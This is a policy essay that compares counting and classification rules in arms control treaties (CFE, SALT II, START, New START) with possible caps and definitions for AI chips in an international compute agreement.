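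The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists 21 tank designs, including the T-34, which the Soviet Union built during the Second World War, and the Leopard 2, which West Germany introduced in 1979. A T-34 would have had almost no chance against a Leopard 2, but each counted as one tank toward the limit of 20,000. A 120-millimetre mortar counted the same as an American rocket launcher that can fire twelve large rockets in under a minute.

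The negotiators did limit some of the stronger vehicles separately, without having to say how much stronger they were. Of a group's 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles, which carry a cannon, or "heavy armament" vehicles, which carry a larger gun. At most 1,500 could be heavy armament vehicles. A group that filled its ceiling therefore had at least 12,000 plain personnel carriers.

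NATO had good reason to favor equal counting, because the Warsaw Pact had more tanks and many of them were old. In November 1988, NATO said it had 16,424 tanks in Europe and the Pact had 51,500. The Pact published its own figures two months later, with 30,690 for NATO and 59,470 for itself. The two sides disagreed partly about what to include, such as tanks in storage. On either set of figures, the Pact had to give up far more tanks than NATO to reach the limit of 20,000.

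### Scores for weapons and divisions

American analysts compared ground forces with a method called WEI/WUV, short for weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values. They first chose a reference weapon in each category and gave it an index of 1. They then scored the other weapons in the category against it on qualities such as firepower, mobility and protection. Next, they gave each category a weight, largely from the judgement of military officers, to reflect how much a tank matters compared with a howitzer. A division's score was

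S = sum over all weapons of (category weight × weapon index × number held)

Dividing S by the score of a standard US armored division gave the number of *armored division equivalents*, or ADEs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Category weight | US division | Pact division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 100 | 300 with an index of 1.2 = 36,000 | 320 with an index of 0.9 = 28,800 |
| Artillery | 90 | 100 with an index of 1.0 = 9,000 | 200 with an index of 0.8 = 14,400 |
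| Personnel carriers | 10 | 500 with an index of 1.0 = 5,000 | 250 with an index of 1.0 = 2,500 |
| Score | | 50,000 | 45,700 |
| ADEs | | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The Pact division has more tanks and twice as many guns, yet it scores lower. But if the analyst doubles the weight of artillery to 180, the same Pact division comes out ahead, 60,100 to 59,000.

Western estimates from the 1980s put the Pact's lead in central Europe at between 1.2 to 1 and a little over 2 to 1 in ADEs, depending on how long each side had to mobilise. Its lead in tanks across all of Europe was about 2 to 1 or 3 to 1, depending on the count. The Congressional Budget Office included a sample WEI/WUV calculation in both *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance* (1988) and *Effects of a CFE Treaty* (1990), so American analysts were using weighted scores to judge a treaty that had no weights.

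The CIA's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe* (1977) describes a classified Soviet document with numerical ratings for both alliances' equipment and divisions. The agency compared these ratings with American armored division equivalents and concluded that Soviet and American planners assessed the balance between the two sides' divisions similarly.

That makes it harder to argue that the two sides could never have agreed on weights. But planners can use a rough score privately and revise it when they like, while a score in a treaty would have been fixed. The parties would have needed scores for well over a hundred designs, plus an exchange rate between tanks and howitzers if they wanted a single total. They would also have had to reveal how they assessed their own weapons. Weights would also have reduced the cuts NATO most wanted. The Pact's old tanks would have been worth few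 points, so it could have kept more of them.

### Giving away the good tanks

When every tank counts as one, a country that has to make cuts should scrap its worst tanks. NATO applied this logic to the alliance as a whole. Countries with too many modern tanks to fit under their ceilings gave the surplus to allies, who scrapped older ones to make room. Officials called this "cascading".

| Donor | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
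|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,994 | 636 | 180 |
| Germany | 287 | 437 | 131 |
| Netherlands | 169 | 104 | 171 |
| Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 |

Turkey and Greece received about three-quarters of the tanks. Most of these had arrived by October 1993, when a British minister told Parliament that Turkey had received 837 and Greece 843 (Hansard, 1993). The tanks were mainly American M60s and German-built Leopard 1s, and they replaced models such as the M47, which dated from the early 1950s. The United States destroyed only 639 tanks to reach its ceiling, all of them M47s.

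The U.S. Code's *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members* lists enhancing NATO's forces as the programme's first purpose, and it allowed the President to transfer the equipment for free. All of this was legal, and the treaty still required NATO to destroy thousands of weapons, but the weapons that remained were better on average than the ones NATO had started with.

A weighted cap would have limited the transfers. Suppose an M47 counts as 0.6 and an M60 as 1. A country at its cap that scraps 1,000 M47s then has room for only 600 M60s.

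The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked more like this, since they counted each ship by its weight without fuel. The Washington Treaty allowed the United States 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers. The two *Lexington*-class ships took up 66,000 tons at their listed weight, which left 69,000. The US Navy at first planned to use this for five small carriers of 13,800 tons each. The first, *Ranger*, proved too small to be very useful, so the Navy put most of the remaining tonnage into two ships of about 20,000 tons each, which left enough for only one more small carrier. If the treaty had instead capped the number of carriers at seven, the Navy would have had no reason to build small ones.

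Tonnage is a crude measure of capability, because a new ship is usually better than an old one of the same size. A navy could still modernise within its cap, but replacing a small ship with a large one used up more of the cap.

### A cap of 100,000 chips

Chips are easier to weight than tanks because there is only one main category and the US export-control formula already gives each model a number, its TPP. The calculation below compares the H100 and the Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B300, which accounted for most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue by late 2025, according to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. The calculation assumes a TPP of 12,800 for the 910C, about a fifth below the H100's. However, Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reported that DeepSeek's researchers measured the 910C's inference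 performance at only 60 percent of an H100's.

The first rule allows each party 100,000 chips of any kind. The second allows each party 1,582,400,000 TPP, which is exactly 100,000 H100s.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Total TPP of 100,000 chips | Chips allowed under the TPP cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 1.28 billion | 123,625 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 5.40 billion | 29,303 |

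The unit cap favours the United States. If American companies fill it with B300s and Chinese companies with 910Cs, each country has 100,000 chips, but the United States has 4.2 times China's total TPP. Under the TPP cap, both countries have the same total TPP, so China can have more than four chips for each American one.

The two rules can give different results for the same site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, from a mixture of 910Cs and older 910Bs. If all the chips were 910Cs with the rating above, there would be about 100,000 of them, enough to use up China's entire unit cap but only 81 percent of its TPP cap. Since some are weaker 910Bs, the real number of chips is probably higher, which would put the site over the unit cap.

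The TPP cap also has a bias, because it does not count memory. A 910C has 128 gigabytes and a B300 has 288, so China's 123,625 chips would have about 15.8 million gigabytes and the 29,303 American ones about 8.4 million. This would give China an advantage in running large models for many users. The advantage could grow. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's chips will have nearly 3 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028, when Huawei's chips would therefore have 9 times the memory at equal computing power. For now, though, Huawei can hardly get enough advanced memory to build that many chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028.

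### What happens to the old chips

The unit cap would let an owner of 100,000 H100s replace them all with B300s, which would raise its total TPP by a factor of 3.4. It would want to do this as fast as it could afford to, and again with each new generation. A country could also copy NATO's cascade by sending its H100s to an ally, which would then scrap the same number of older A100s. The alliance would have the same number of chips but more computing power.

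Under the TPP cap, the owner has to retire 3.4 H100s for every B300 it installs. Replacing 100,000 H100s with 29,303 B300s cuts the power draw at full load from 70 megawatts to about 41. But the B300's TPP rating is based on its fast 4-bit arithmetic, and an owner that trains models with 8-bit numbers would lose a third of its speed by switching. Many owners would probably keep their H100s until they wore out.

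The unit cap also encourages makers to put more into each unit. The B300 package contains two dies, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each die as a GPU. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Epoch AI counts these as 3 million chips. Counting packages would encourage makers to join three or four dies together, while counting dies would encourage them to make each die as large as possible. A TPP cap avoids this problem because joining two dies also adds their ratings.

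The parties could combine the unit cap with a separate limit on the most powerful chips, as the CFE negotiators did for armoured vehicles. If only 20,000 of the 100,000 chips could have a TPP above 20,000, the United States could have 20,000 B300s and 80,000 H100s, with a total TPP of about 2.35 billion. That would be 1.8 times the total for 100,000 910Cs, down from 4.2 times without the extra limit. Nvidia would soon design a chip just below the threshold, as it designed the H20 to fit the export controls, but replacing the H100s with 80,000 of those would raise the American total only to 2.68 billion. The combined limits might appeal to governments that want simple inspections and can accept a moderate gap. They would be less attractive to China, which would start with a lower total TPP under any version of the unit cap.

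### Sixteen H100s

The most detailed treaty draft for AI so far weights chips by capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers AI much smarter than humans likely to cause human extinction. The November 2025 draft would require any cluster of chips with a capacity above 16 *H100-equivalents* to be in a declared facility that the parties monitor. This limit does not restrict how many chips a country may own.

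An H100-equivalent is a quantity of hardware that matches one H100 on a stated measure. In the draft the measure is TPP, and a cluster's capacity is the sum of the TPP of its chips:

16 × 15,824 = 253,184

The draft also has a second test, for memory. A cluster needs monitoring if its chips have more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The two tests together give quite different results from TPP alone:

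| Chip | Most allowed by TPP | Most allowed by memory | Most allowed without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H20 (96 GB) | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| Ascend 910C (128 GB) | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Nvidia B300 (288 GB) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The memory test largely closes the H20 loophole without a formula that combines memory and speed. A treaty with a national cap could do the same by setting separate totals for TPP and memory.

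Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because of how long illegal training would take. With 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the threshold above which training would need approval. Reaching 10²⁴, above which the draft bans training, would take two years. Scher and colleagues also note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely have that many, and that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find. They would consider lowering the limit to 8.

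An operator could try to split a large cluster into small ones, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links, or work together on a job. Three H100 servers with eight chips each in one building would therefore need monitoring. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

### The same unit with a different formula

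Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents but calculates them differently. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it believes the major AI companies now use them widely for both training and inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion.

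Epoch AI notes that the choice between 8-bit operations and TPP usually makes little difference, but the B300 is an exception. At about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, it counts as 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's method and 3.4 by the MIRI draft's. Without the memory test, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow seven B300s by Epoch AI's method and four by the MIRI draft's.

Even Epoch AI has varied its formula. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converted chips by their 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI has used TPP to compare performance per dollar. Researchers can change formulas as the technology changes, but a treaty that capped "H100-equivalents" without specifying the formula would let each party choose the one that favored its own chips.

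In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose by about 77 percent. If a treaty had frozen 8-bit computing power that year, owners could still have run far more agents within the cap by moving to the newer chips.

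## Telling a new type from a variant

Epoch AI and the MIRI draft each calculate one figure per chip model, so both depend on what counts as a model. Nvidia sells the H100 in several versions with different speeds, and its H200 has the same processor with more memory. START's negotiators faced the same problem with missiles, which their owners modify over decades of service. They had to decide when a modified missile was still a variant that kept the old rating and when it was a new type with its own rating.

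START did not let a side raise a type's rating, so a country that wanted more warheads on an improved missile had to show that the missile was a new type. But a country could not download a new type, and the treaty text from the US State Department bans new heavy missiles, those with a launch weight above 106 tonnes or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile, so a missile's classification could determine whether it was legal.

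### What made a missile new

Both treaties used physical measurements. START's are in the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, and a missile needed to pass only one of the tests to be a new type:

| Characteristic | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Propellant of any stage (liquid or solid) | Any change | Any change |
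| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage is also at least 5% longer or shorter |

Suppose an old missile weighs 40 tonnes at launch and has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. Its owner improves the fuel and the casings. The new version has the same dimensions, but it weighs 43 tonnes at launch, 7.5 percent more, and has a throw-weight of 1,300 kilograms, 30 percent more. Under SALT II, either increase makes it a new type. Under START, it is a variant because the launch weight has changed by less than 10 percent and the first stage is the same length.

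The thresholds differ because the negotiators were guarding against opposite abuses. SALT II's negotiators wanted to slow the development of better missiles, so they set a low threshold to stop a country from passing off a new missile as an old one. START allowed most new types but gave them new ratings, so a country might make a small change to a missile just to get a new rating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that the American side wanted a new type to require significant effort, including engineering and flight tests.

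A new type had to differ from every type already declared, though it could differ from one in its stages and from another in its diameter. A country could not get a new rating by moving a land-based missile to a submarine. The first stage's length was the length of its solid-fuel motor or the combined length of its liquid-fuel tanks, so a longer outer casing would not have counted as a longer first stage. If a country claimed that a missile was a new type because of its launch weight, the other side could have the old and new missiles weighed.

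Throw-weight was harder to determine, because a missile can carry more over a shorter distance. The US State Department's *Throw-weight Protocol* required the owner of a new type of land-based missile to demonstrate a throw-weight at least as great as the missile's calculated throw-weight at a range of 11,000 kilometres. The first seven test flights did not count unless their throw-weight was considerably greater than that of later flights.

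SALT II also fixed the baseline for comparisons as the missiles flight-tested by 1 May 1979, according to the US State Department's text of the treaty. A country therefore could not make a series of 4 percent changes and measure each one from the last. A missile did not become a new type merely because removing reentry vehicles made it lighter.

### The SS-25

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with multiple warheads, in 1982 and told the United States this was its one permitted new type. In early 1983 it began testing a second missile, the SS-25, which had one warhead and travelled on a truck. Moscow said this was a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The SS-13 and SS-25 both had three solid-fuel stages, so the dispute was about the percentage differences between them.

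According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. The Soviet Union did not disclose its missiles' specifications, so American analysts calculated them from observations of test flights and from the data the missiles radioed to the ground. The Soviet Union encrypted much of that data, and American officials said it did so most heavily for the SS-25.

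Marshal Akhromeyev replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile, the SS-13, and overestimated the new one, the SS-25. The errors need not have been enormous. If the American estimates were 100 for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25 on some scale, true values of 120 and 126 would have put the SS-25 exactly at the 5 percent limit. The SS-13 estimate would then have been too low by a sixth of the true value, and the SS-25 estimate too high by about a sixth of the estimate itself.

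The Soviet defence also led to a second accusation. If an existing type of missile carried a single reentry vehicle and a device to aim it, SALT II required the reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that the missile would not have room for more. This rule exempted new types but not versions of the SS-13, and the US government said that the SS-25's reentry vehicle was too light.

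Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the SS-25 "an unquestionable violation of Soviet assurances" when he confirmed its deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*). A Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman denied any breach (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*). By Weinberger's count, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 of the missiles by June 1986. By then, Ronald Reagan had cited Soviet violations in announcing that the United States would exceed SALT II's limits.

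The two governments never settled the argument under SALT II, but START largely resolved it. START lists the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types, although their Soviet names, RS-12 and RS-12M, suggest an original and a modernised version. In the treaty's data exchange, the Soviet Union gave their throw-weights as 600 and 1,000 kilograms, an increase of 67 percent. START measured throw-weight somewhat differently from SALT II, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

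### The RS-24

Two decades later Moscow had the opposite interest. The Topol-M, which entered service in 1997, counted as carrying one warhead under START. In May 2007 Russia first flew the RS-24, a similar missile with multiple warheads. START barred Russia from testing or deploying a variant of the Topol-M with more than one reentry vehicle, but if the RS-24 was a new type, Russia could test it with several and accept a higher rating.

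American critics argued that the RS-24 was a Topol-M with a different front end. The same design bureau had developed both, and they had the same number of solid-fuel stages, looked much alike and used similar launch vehicles. Russia's rocket forces said that the RS-24 complied with START.

The public evidence was not good enough to decide who was right. A Topol-M weighs about 47 tonnes, so the RS-24 would have had to weigh nearly 52 to pass the launch-weight test. Most published estimates are around 49 or 50. To pass the diameter test, its first stage would have had to be only about 9 centimetres wider than the Topol-M's, and published figures for the two missiles disagree by more than that. Russia could also have relied on throw-weight and a change in first-stage length, neither of which an outsider could easily check.

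Russia flew the RS-24 three times while START was in force but waited to deploy it. The commander of the rocket forces said in 2009 that deployment would begin after the treaty expired that December. New START then listed the RS-24 and the Topol-M as separate types, but the distinction mattered much less because the new treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile. American intelligence agencies still call the Topol-M the SS-27 Mod 1 and the RS-24 the SS-27 Mod 2, as if they were versions of the same missile.

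### Every model and version

The CFE negotiators listed each type by name in their *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* and counted all its models and versions as that type, instead of using percentages. A country could not remove a Leopard 2 from the count by giving it a new engine or renaming it. This worked well partly because every tank counted as one, so an improved version had the same rating as the original whether the parties called it a variant or a new type.

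The rule caused more trouble for armoured personnel carriers, because armies use the same hull for many jobs. The American M113 can carry an infantry squad, but other versions are mortar carriers or command posts. The parties made lists of *look-alikes*, versions that did not count toward the limits. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* defines a look-alike as a vehicle with the same chassis and a similar exterior that has no gun of 20 millimetres or more and cannot carry an infantry squad. Countries still had to report their look-alikes and supply photographs of the interior.

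The parties were particular about the Soviet MT-LB, a light armoured vehicle that could carry troops or tow a gun and that counted as a personnel carrier. A footnote allowed countries to convert MT-LBs into look-alikes within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force. They had to remove the squad seating on the left side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. An MT-LB without these changes still counted, even if its owner used it only to tow guns.

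A workshop could presumably remove the racks and reinstall the seats, but an inspector who opened the door would see the change. The treaty judged each vehicle by what it could physically carry, and the parties had agreed in advance on exactly which alterations were enough.

A country had to notify the others when a new type, model or version of equipment entered service, and within 60 days the parties had to start updating the lists. These updates did not count as amendments to the treaty, so parliaments did not have to ratify them. Chip makers bring out new models every year or so, and a chip treaty would need an update process at least as quick as this one.

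### Where one H100 ends

The versions of the H100 differ mainly in how Nvidia mounts and powers the processor. The SXM version is a module that bolts onto a server's main board and can draw 700 watts. The PCIe version is a card that fits a standard slot and draws half as much power, with 114 processing blocks switched on compared with the SXM version's 132. The NVL version is also a card, and Nvidia introduced it in linked pairs for running language models.

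Huawei sorts its Ascend 910B chips into grades, from the B1 down to the B4, by speed and by how many processing cores are switched on. The 910C contains two 910B dies. The figures below for Huawei's chips are outside estimates.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit throughput (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 80 |
| H100 PCIe | 756 | 80 |
| H100 NVL (one card) | 835 | 94 |
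| H200 SXM | 989 | 141 |
| Ascend 910B1 | about 400 | 64 |
| Ascend 910B4 | about 280 | 32 |
| Ascend 910C | about 800 | 128 |

Manufacturers' product names are a poor guide to where one type ends and another begins. The H100 SXM is 31 percent faster than the H100 PCIe, though both are called H100. The H200 has a new name but the same arithmetic speed as the H100 SXM. START's negotiators had the same problem with aircraft. The Soviet Union called its Tu-142 patrol plane a separate type from the Tu-95 bomber, but an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists describes their designs as essentially identical. The parties covered the Tu-142 by name in a separate agreed statement.

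### A possible definition

A definition for chips could follow START's pattern. A chip would be a new type if it differed from every declared type in at least one of these respects:

- the number of dies that do AI arithmetic in the package
- the generation of the manufacturing process for those dies, such as 7-nanometre or 5-nanometre
- dense throughput, by 20 percent or more
- memory in the package, by 25 percent or more

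Under this definition, the chips in the table would come out as follows:

| Chip | Compared with | Throughput | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | H100 SXM | −24% | same | New type |
| H100 NVL | H100 SXM | −16% | +18% | Variant |
| H100 NVL | H100 PCIe | +10% | +18% | Variant |
| H200 SXM | H100 SXM | same | +76% | New type |
| Ascend 910B4 | Ascend 910B1 | −30% | −50% | New type |
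| Ascend 910C | Ascend 910B1 | +100% | +100% | New type (two dies) |

Most of these results are sensible. The H200 would become a new type because of its memory, but if ratings were based on TPP, it would have the same rating as the H100 SXM, so the separate type would matter only if the parties also limited memory. The process test is deliberately loose because Huawei has used 910B dies from both TSMC and the Chinese foundry SMIC. If a change of foundry made a chip a new type, two chips with the same name and nearly the same speed would need separate entries, and inspectors would have to open the packages to tell them apart.

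The H100 NVL is a problem because it is similar enough to both of the other H100s to count as a variant of either. Its owner would naturally classify it as a variant of the PCIe version, which has a TPP of 12,096, compared with 13,360 for the NVL. For 100,000 cards, this would leave about 126 million TPP uncounted, roughly the total for 8,000 H100 SXMs.

Lowering the throughput threshold to 10 percent would make the NVL a new type, since it is 10.4 percent faster than the PCIe version. But that is a very narrow margin, and Nvidia could avoid it by lowering the card's official speed by half a percent. (Nvidia has already changed this figure once. It first advertised the NVL at the same speed per card as the SXM version.)

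The parties should probably treat increases and decreases differently, as both missile treaties did in places. They could let a chip take an existing type's rating only if it is no more than 5 percent faster than that type. The NVL could not then count as a PCIe card. It would count as an SXM, at 18 percent more than its real TPP, unless its owner declared it as a separate type and supplied evidence for a lower rating. Owners have good reason to do this for a weaker chip but not for a stronger one, so a stronger chip should need a new rating automatically.

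### Updates and bundles

A chip's owner can change its speed with software, whereas a missile's owner had to build and fly something to make a new type. The H100 SXM can run at up to 1.98 billion clock cycles per second, 8 percent faster than the 1.83 billion used to calculate its advertised throughput. If the original firmware had capped the chip at the lower speed and an update had then raised the cap by 8 percent, the draft definition would not have counted the updated chip as a new type. A country with 1 million of them would have gained the peak throughput of about 80,000 more without declaring any more chips.

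If each version is compared only with the one before it, a series of updates could pass the 20 percent threshold without triggering a new rating. Two increases of 15 percent, for example, compound to about 32 percent. The parties could prevent this by using a fixed starting point, as SALT II did, and comparing every version with the chip as first declared. They would also have to apply the test to chips already installed. Once any unit of a type had firmware that took it past the threshold, every unit that could run that firmware would get the new rating.

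Bundling an AI chip with other hardware can also get around the definition. Nvidia's GH200 puts an H100-class processor on one module with an ordinary computer processor. The AI processor has 96 gigabytes of its own memory, 20 percent more than the H100 SXM, and about the same throughput, so it would be a variant of the H100. But it can also use up to 480 gigabytes of the other processor's memory over a fast link. Although that memory is slower, it lets one chip work with models that would otherwise need several. The draft doesn't count it because the definition covers only memory inside the AI chip's package.

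An owner could declare a linked pair of NVL cards as a single H100 and still pass the die test, because each card has its own package with one die. At the H100 SXM's rating, 100,000 pairs would count as 1.58 billion TPP, although they contain 200,000 processors with a total of 2.67 billion. The definition would also need a rule that every package counts separately, even when the maker sells several as one product.

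### Counting the whole family

The parties could avoid most of these arguments by adopting the CFE rule. All chips with the same processor design would count as one type, at the rating of the strongest version. Firmware updates would matter less, and a maker could not lower a chip's rating by renaming it or switching off a few blocks.

But weak versions would then count for too much. An H100 PCIe would count for 31 percent more than its real TPP, and a 910B4 for about 43 percent more if rated as a 910B1. With a single "Ascend 910" family, the overcount would be larger, because the original Ascend 910, from 2019, has a TPP of about 4,100 and would count the same as a 910C, which has about 12,800.

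The H20, Nvidia's cut-down H100 for China, would be the most contentious case. It has a TPP of 2,368 but would count as 15,824. A country with 200,000 H20s would have to declare nearly 3.2 billion TPP for chips that total less than 0.5 billion. Almost all of the overcount would fall on China, which would be unlikely to agree.

A list of look-alikes could deal with such cases. The parties would name the H20 as an exception and give it a lower rating if Nvidia had fused off the missing units. The fused-off units would be equivalent to the MT-LB's welded racks, but an inspector could not see a disabled circuit by looking inside. The owner would therefore have to let the other side examine and test samples, much as START required each new missile type or variant to be put on display (US State Department, *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol*).

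The H100 PCIe might not be worth its own exception. A country with only a few thousand could accept the higher rating and avoid the inspections, but one with 100,000 would give up about 373 million TPP of its allowance, enough for 23,500 more H100 SXMs.

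## Exhibiting a new type and benchmarking it jointly

Once the parties agree that a chip is a new type, they need figures for it that both trust. Under START, the owner of a new missile declared its measurements and then let the other side come and check them. Inspectors can confirm a missile's length with a tape measure, but they have to run a chip to confirm its speed. The closest precedent is from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods.

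### Displays under START

A side that had a new type of missile or bomber notified the other through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices with a permanent link. The receiving office had one hour to acknowledge the message. The owner also had to hold an *exhibition*, a scheduled display at which inspectors compared the weapon with its declared data. The treaty text from the U.S. Department of State provides for these exhibitions:

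| Exhibition | What the owner displays | What the inspectors confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | A missile of each type and variant, and each version of its mobile launcher | Dimensions and other declared data |
| Distinguishability | Bombers of each type and variant, and long-range nuclear cruise missiles | The features that tell them apart, and how many cruise missiles a bomber is equipped for |
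| Baseline | Every bomber declared as non-nuclear, retired or for training only | That the aircraft meets the treaty's standards for conversion |

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* notes that the bomber displays also prepared inspectors to recognise the same aircraft on later visits to air bases.

The two sides agreed to exhibit their existing weapons within 240 days of signing, by late March 1992, more than two and a half years before START took effect. They had to exhibit anything they had missed within 45 days of that date. Some questions took longer, and the parties later added an annex under which Russia exhibited four types of submarine missile to further confirm the size of their first stages.

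Exhibitions mattered for the rating of cruise-missile bombers beyond the discounted quota, because the owner had to demonstrate there how many missiles those bombers were equipped for. An exhibition did not set a missile's warhead number.

START also had a rule for sampling a fleet. If a side flight-tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from a type of bomber that had never launched one, it had to display 30 percent of that type's other nuclear bombers at each base, or six at a base with 20. Inspectors were to look for features that distinguished these bombers from the ones equipped for cruise missiles.

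### The RS-24, the B-1B and Avangard

New START kept exhibitions but simplified them. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* required an owner to show the features of each new type, and to show the result the first time it converted a weapon of a given type.

Russia exhibited the RS-24 missile and its launcher in March 2011, the month after New START took effect. Russia had first deployed the missile after START expired, so this was American inspectors' first chance to examine it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview*. Inspectors could measure its dimensions, which outsiders had been guessing at.

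Around the same time, the United States exhibited the B-2A and B-1B bombers and a submarine it had converted to carry cruise missiles. The B-1B exhibition was meant to show that the aircraft could no longer use nuclear weapons. Afterwards, B-1Bs stopped counting toward the limit on deployed bombers (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012), so a single exhibition could change how dozens of aircraft counted.

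Russia also showed American inspectors Avangard, a glider that a ballistic missile carries to high speed and that can then manoeuvre towards its target. The Russian defence ministry announced the display on 26 November 2019, so the Congressional Research Service's date of November 2018 appears to be a mistake. Russia put its first Avangards into service a month after the display, so in this case the inspectors saw the weapon before it was deployed.

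Visitors to an exhibition did not have to accept what they saw. Russia complained that it could not confirm that American changes to B-52 bombers and Trident II launch tubes were permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty required the owner to demonstrate its method if the other side questioned it, but gave the other side no right to demand a different one. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without settling the dispute. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

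### A photograph beside a scale

Because the CFE Treaty covered so many parties and types of equipment, its negotiators relied largely on paperwork to introduce each type. Under the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, each country chose one model of each of its types as an *exemplar* and supplied photographs of it from the side, front and top. Other models needed their own photographs only if they looked significantly different.

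The negotiators required the photographs to be black and white, measure 13 by 18 centimetres, and show the vehicle filling at least 80 percent of the picture in one direction. A measuring rod with alternating black and white half-metre sections had to stand against the vehicle or close to it. A 7-metre tank should be as long as 14 of these sections, so anyone with a ruler could check its size from the photograph.

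The technical data were much sparser. For a tank, a country gave the type, its national name, the calibre of its main gun and its unladen weight. For a combat aircraft, it gave only the type and the name. Since every tank counted as one, the other parties needed to know only that a vehicle was a tank and how to recognise it.

A country had to send the data and photographs with its notice of a new type or model. The notice also started the 60-day period for updating the lists. Each country was responsible only for the accuracy of the data on its own equipment. If Germany and Greece both had Leopard 1 tanks, each supplied its own figures, and a false figure from one would probably have stood out.

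### Two explosions in 1988

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion's energy, or *yield*.

The Soviet Union preferred to use earthquake recorders. Seismologists estimate the yield Y in kilotons from the magnitude m of the seismic waves:

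m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

The value of b is around 0.75, but a depends on the rock under the test site. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the older, colder rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Suppose a is 4.10 for Nevada and 4.45 for Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test of 115 kilotons would then have a magnitude of 6.0. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would calculate a yield of about 340 kilotons and conclude that a legal test had been more than twice the limit. American analysts did correct for the difference, but they disagreed about its size.

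The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They use electrical pulses to track the cable's length as it shrinks, which gives the speed of the shock. The distance the shock has travelled by a given moment grows only with about the sixth root of the yield, so a 1 percent error in the distance produces an error of about 6 percent in the yield, and engineers have to survey the hole very carefully. The administration said that the method was accurate to within about 30 percent, while seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

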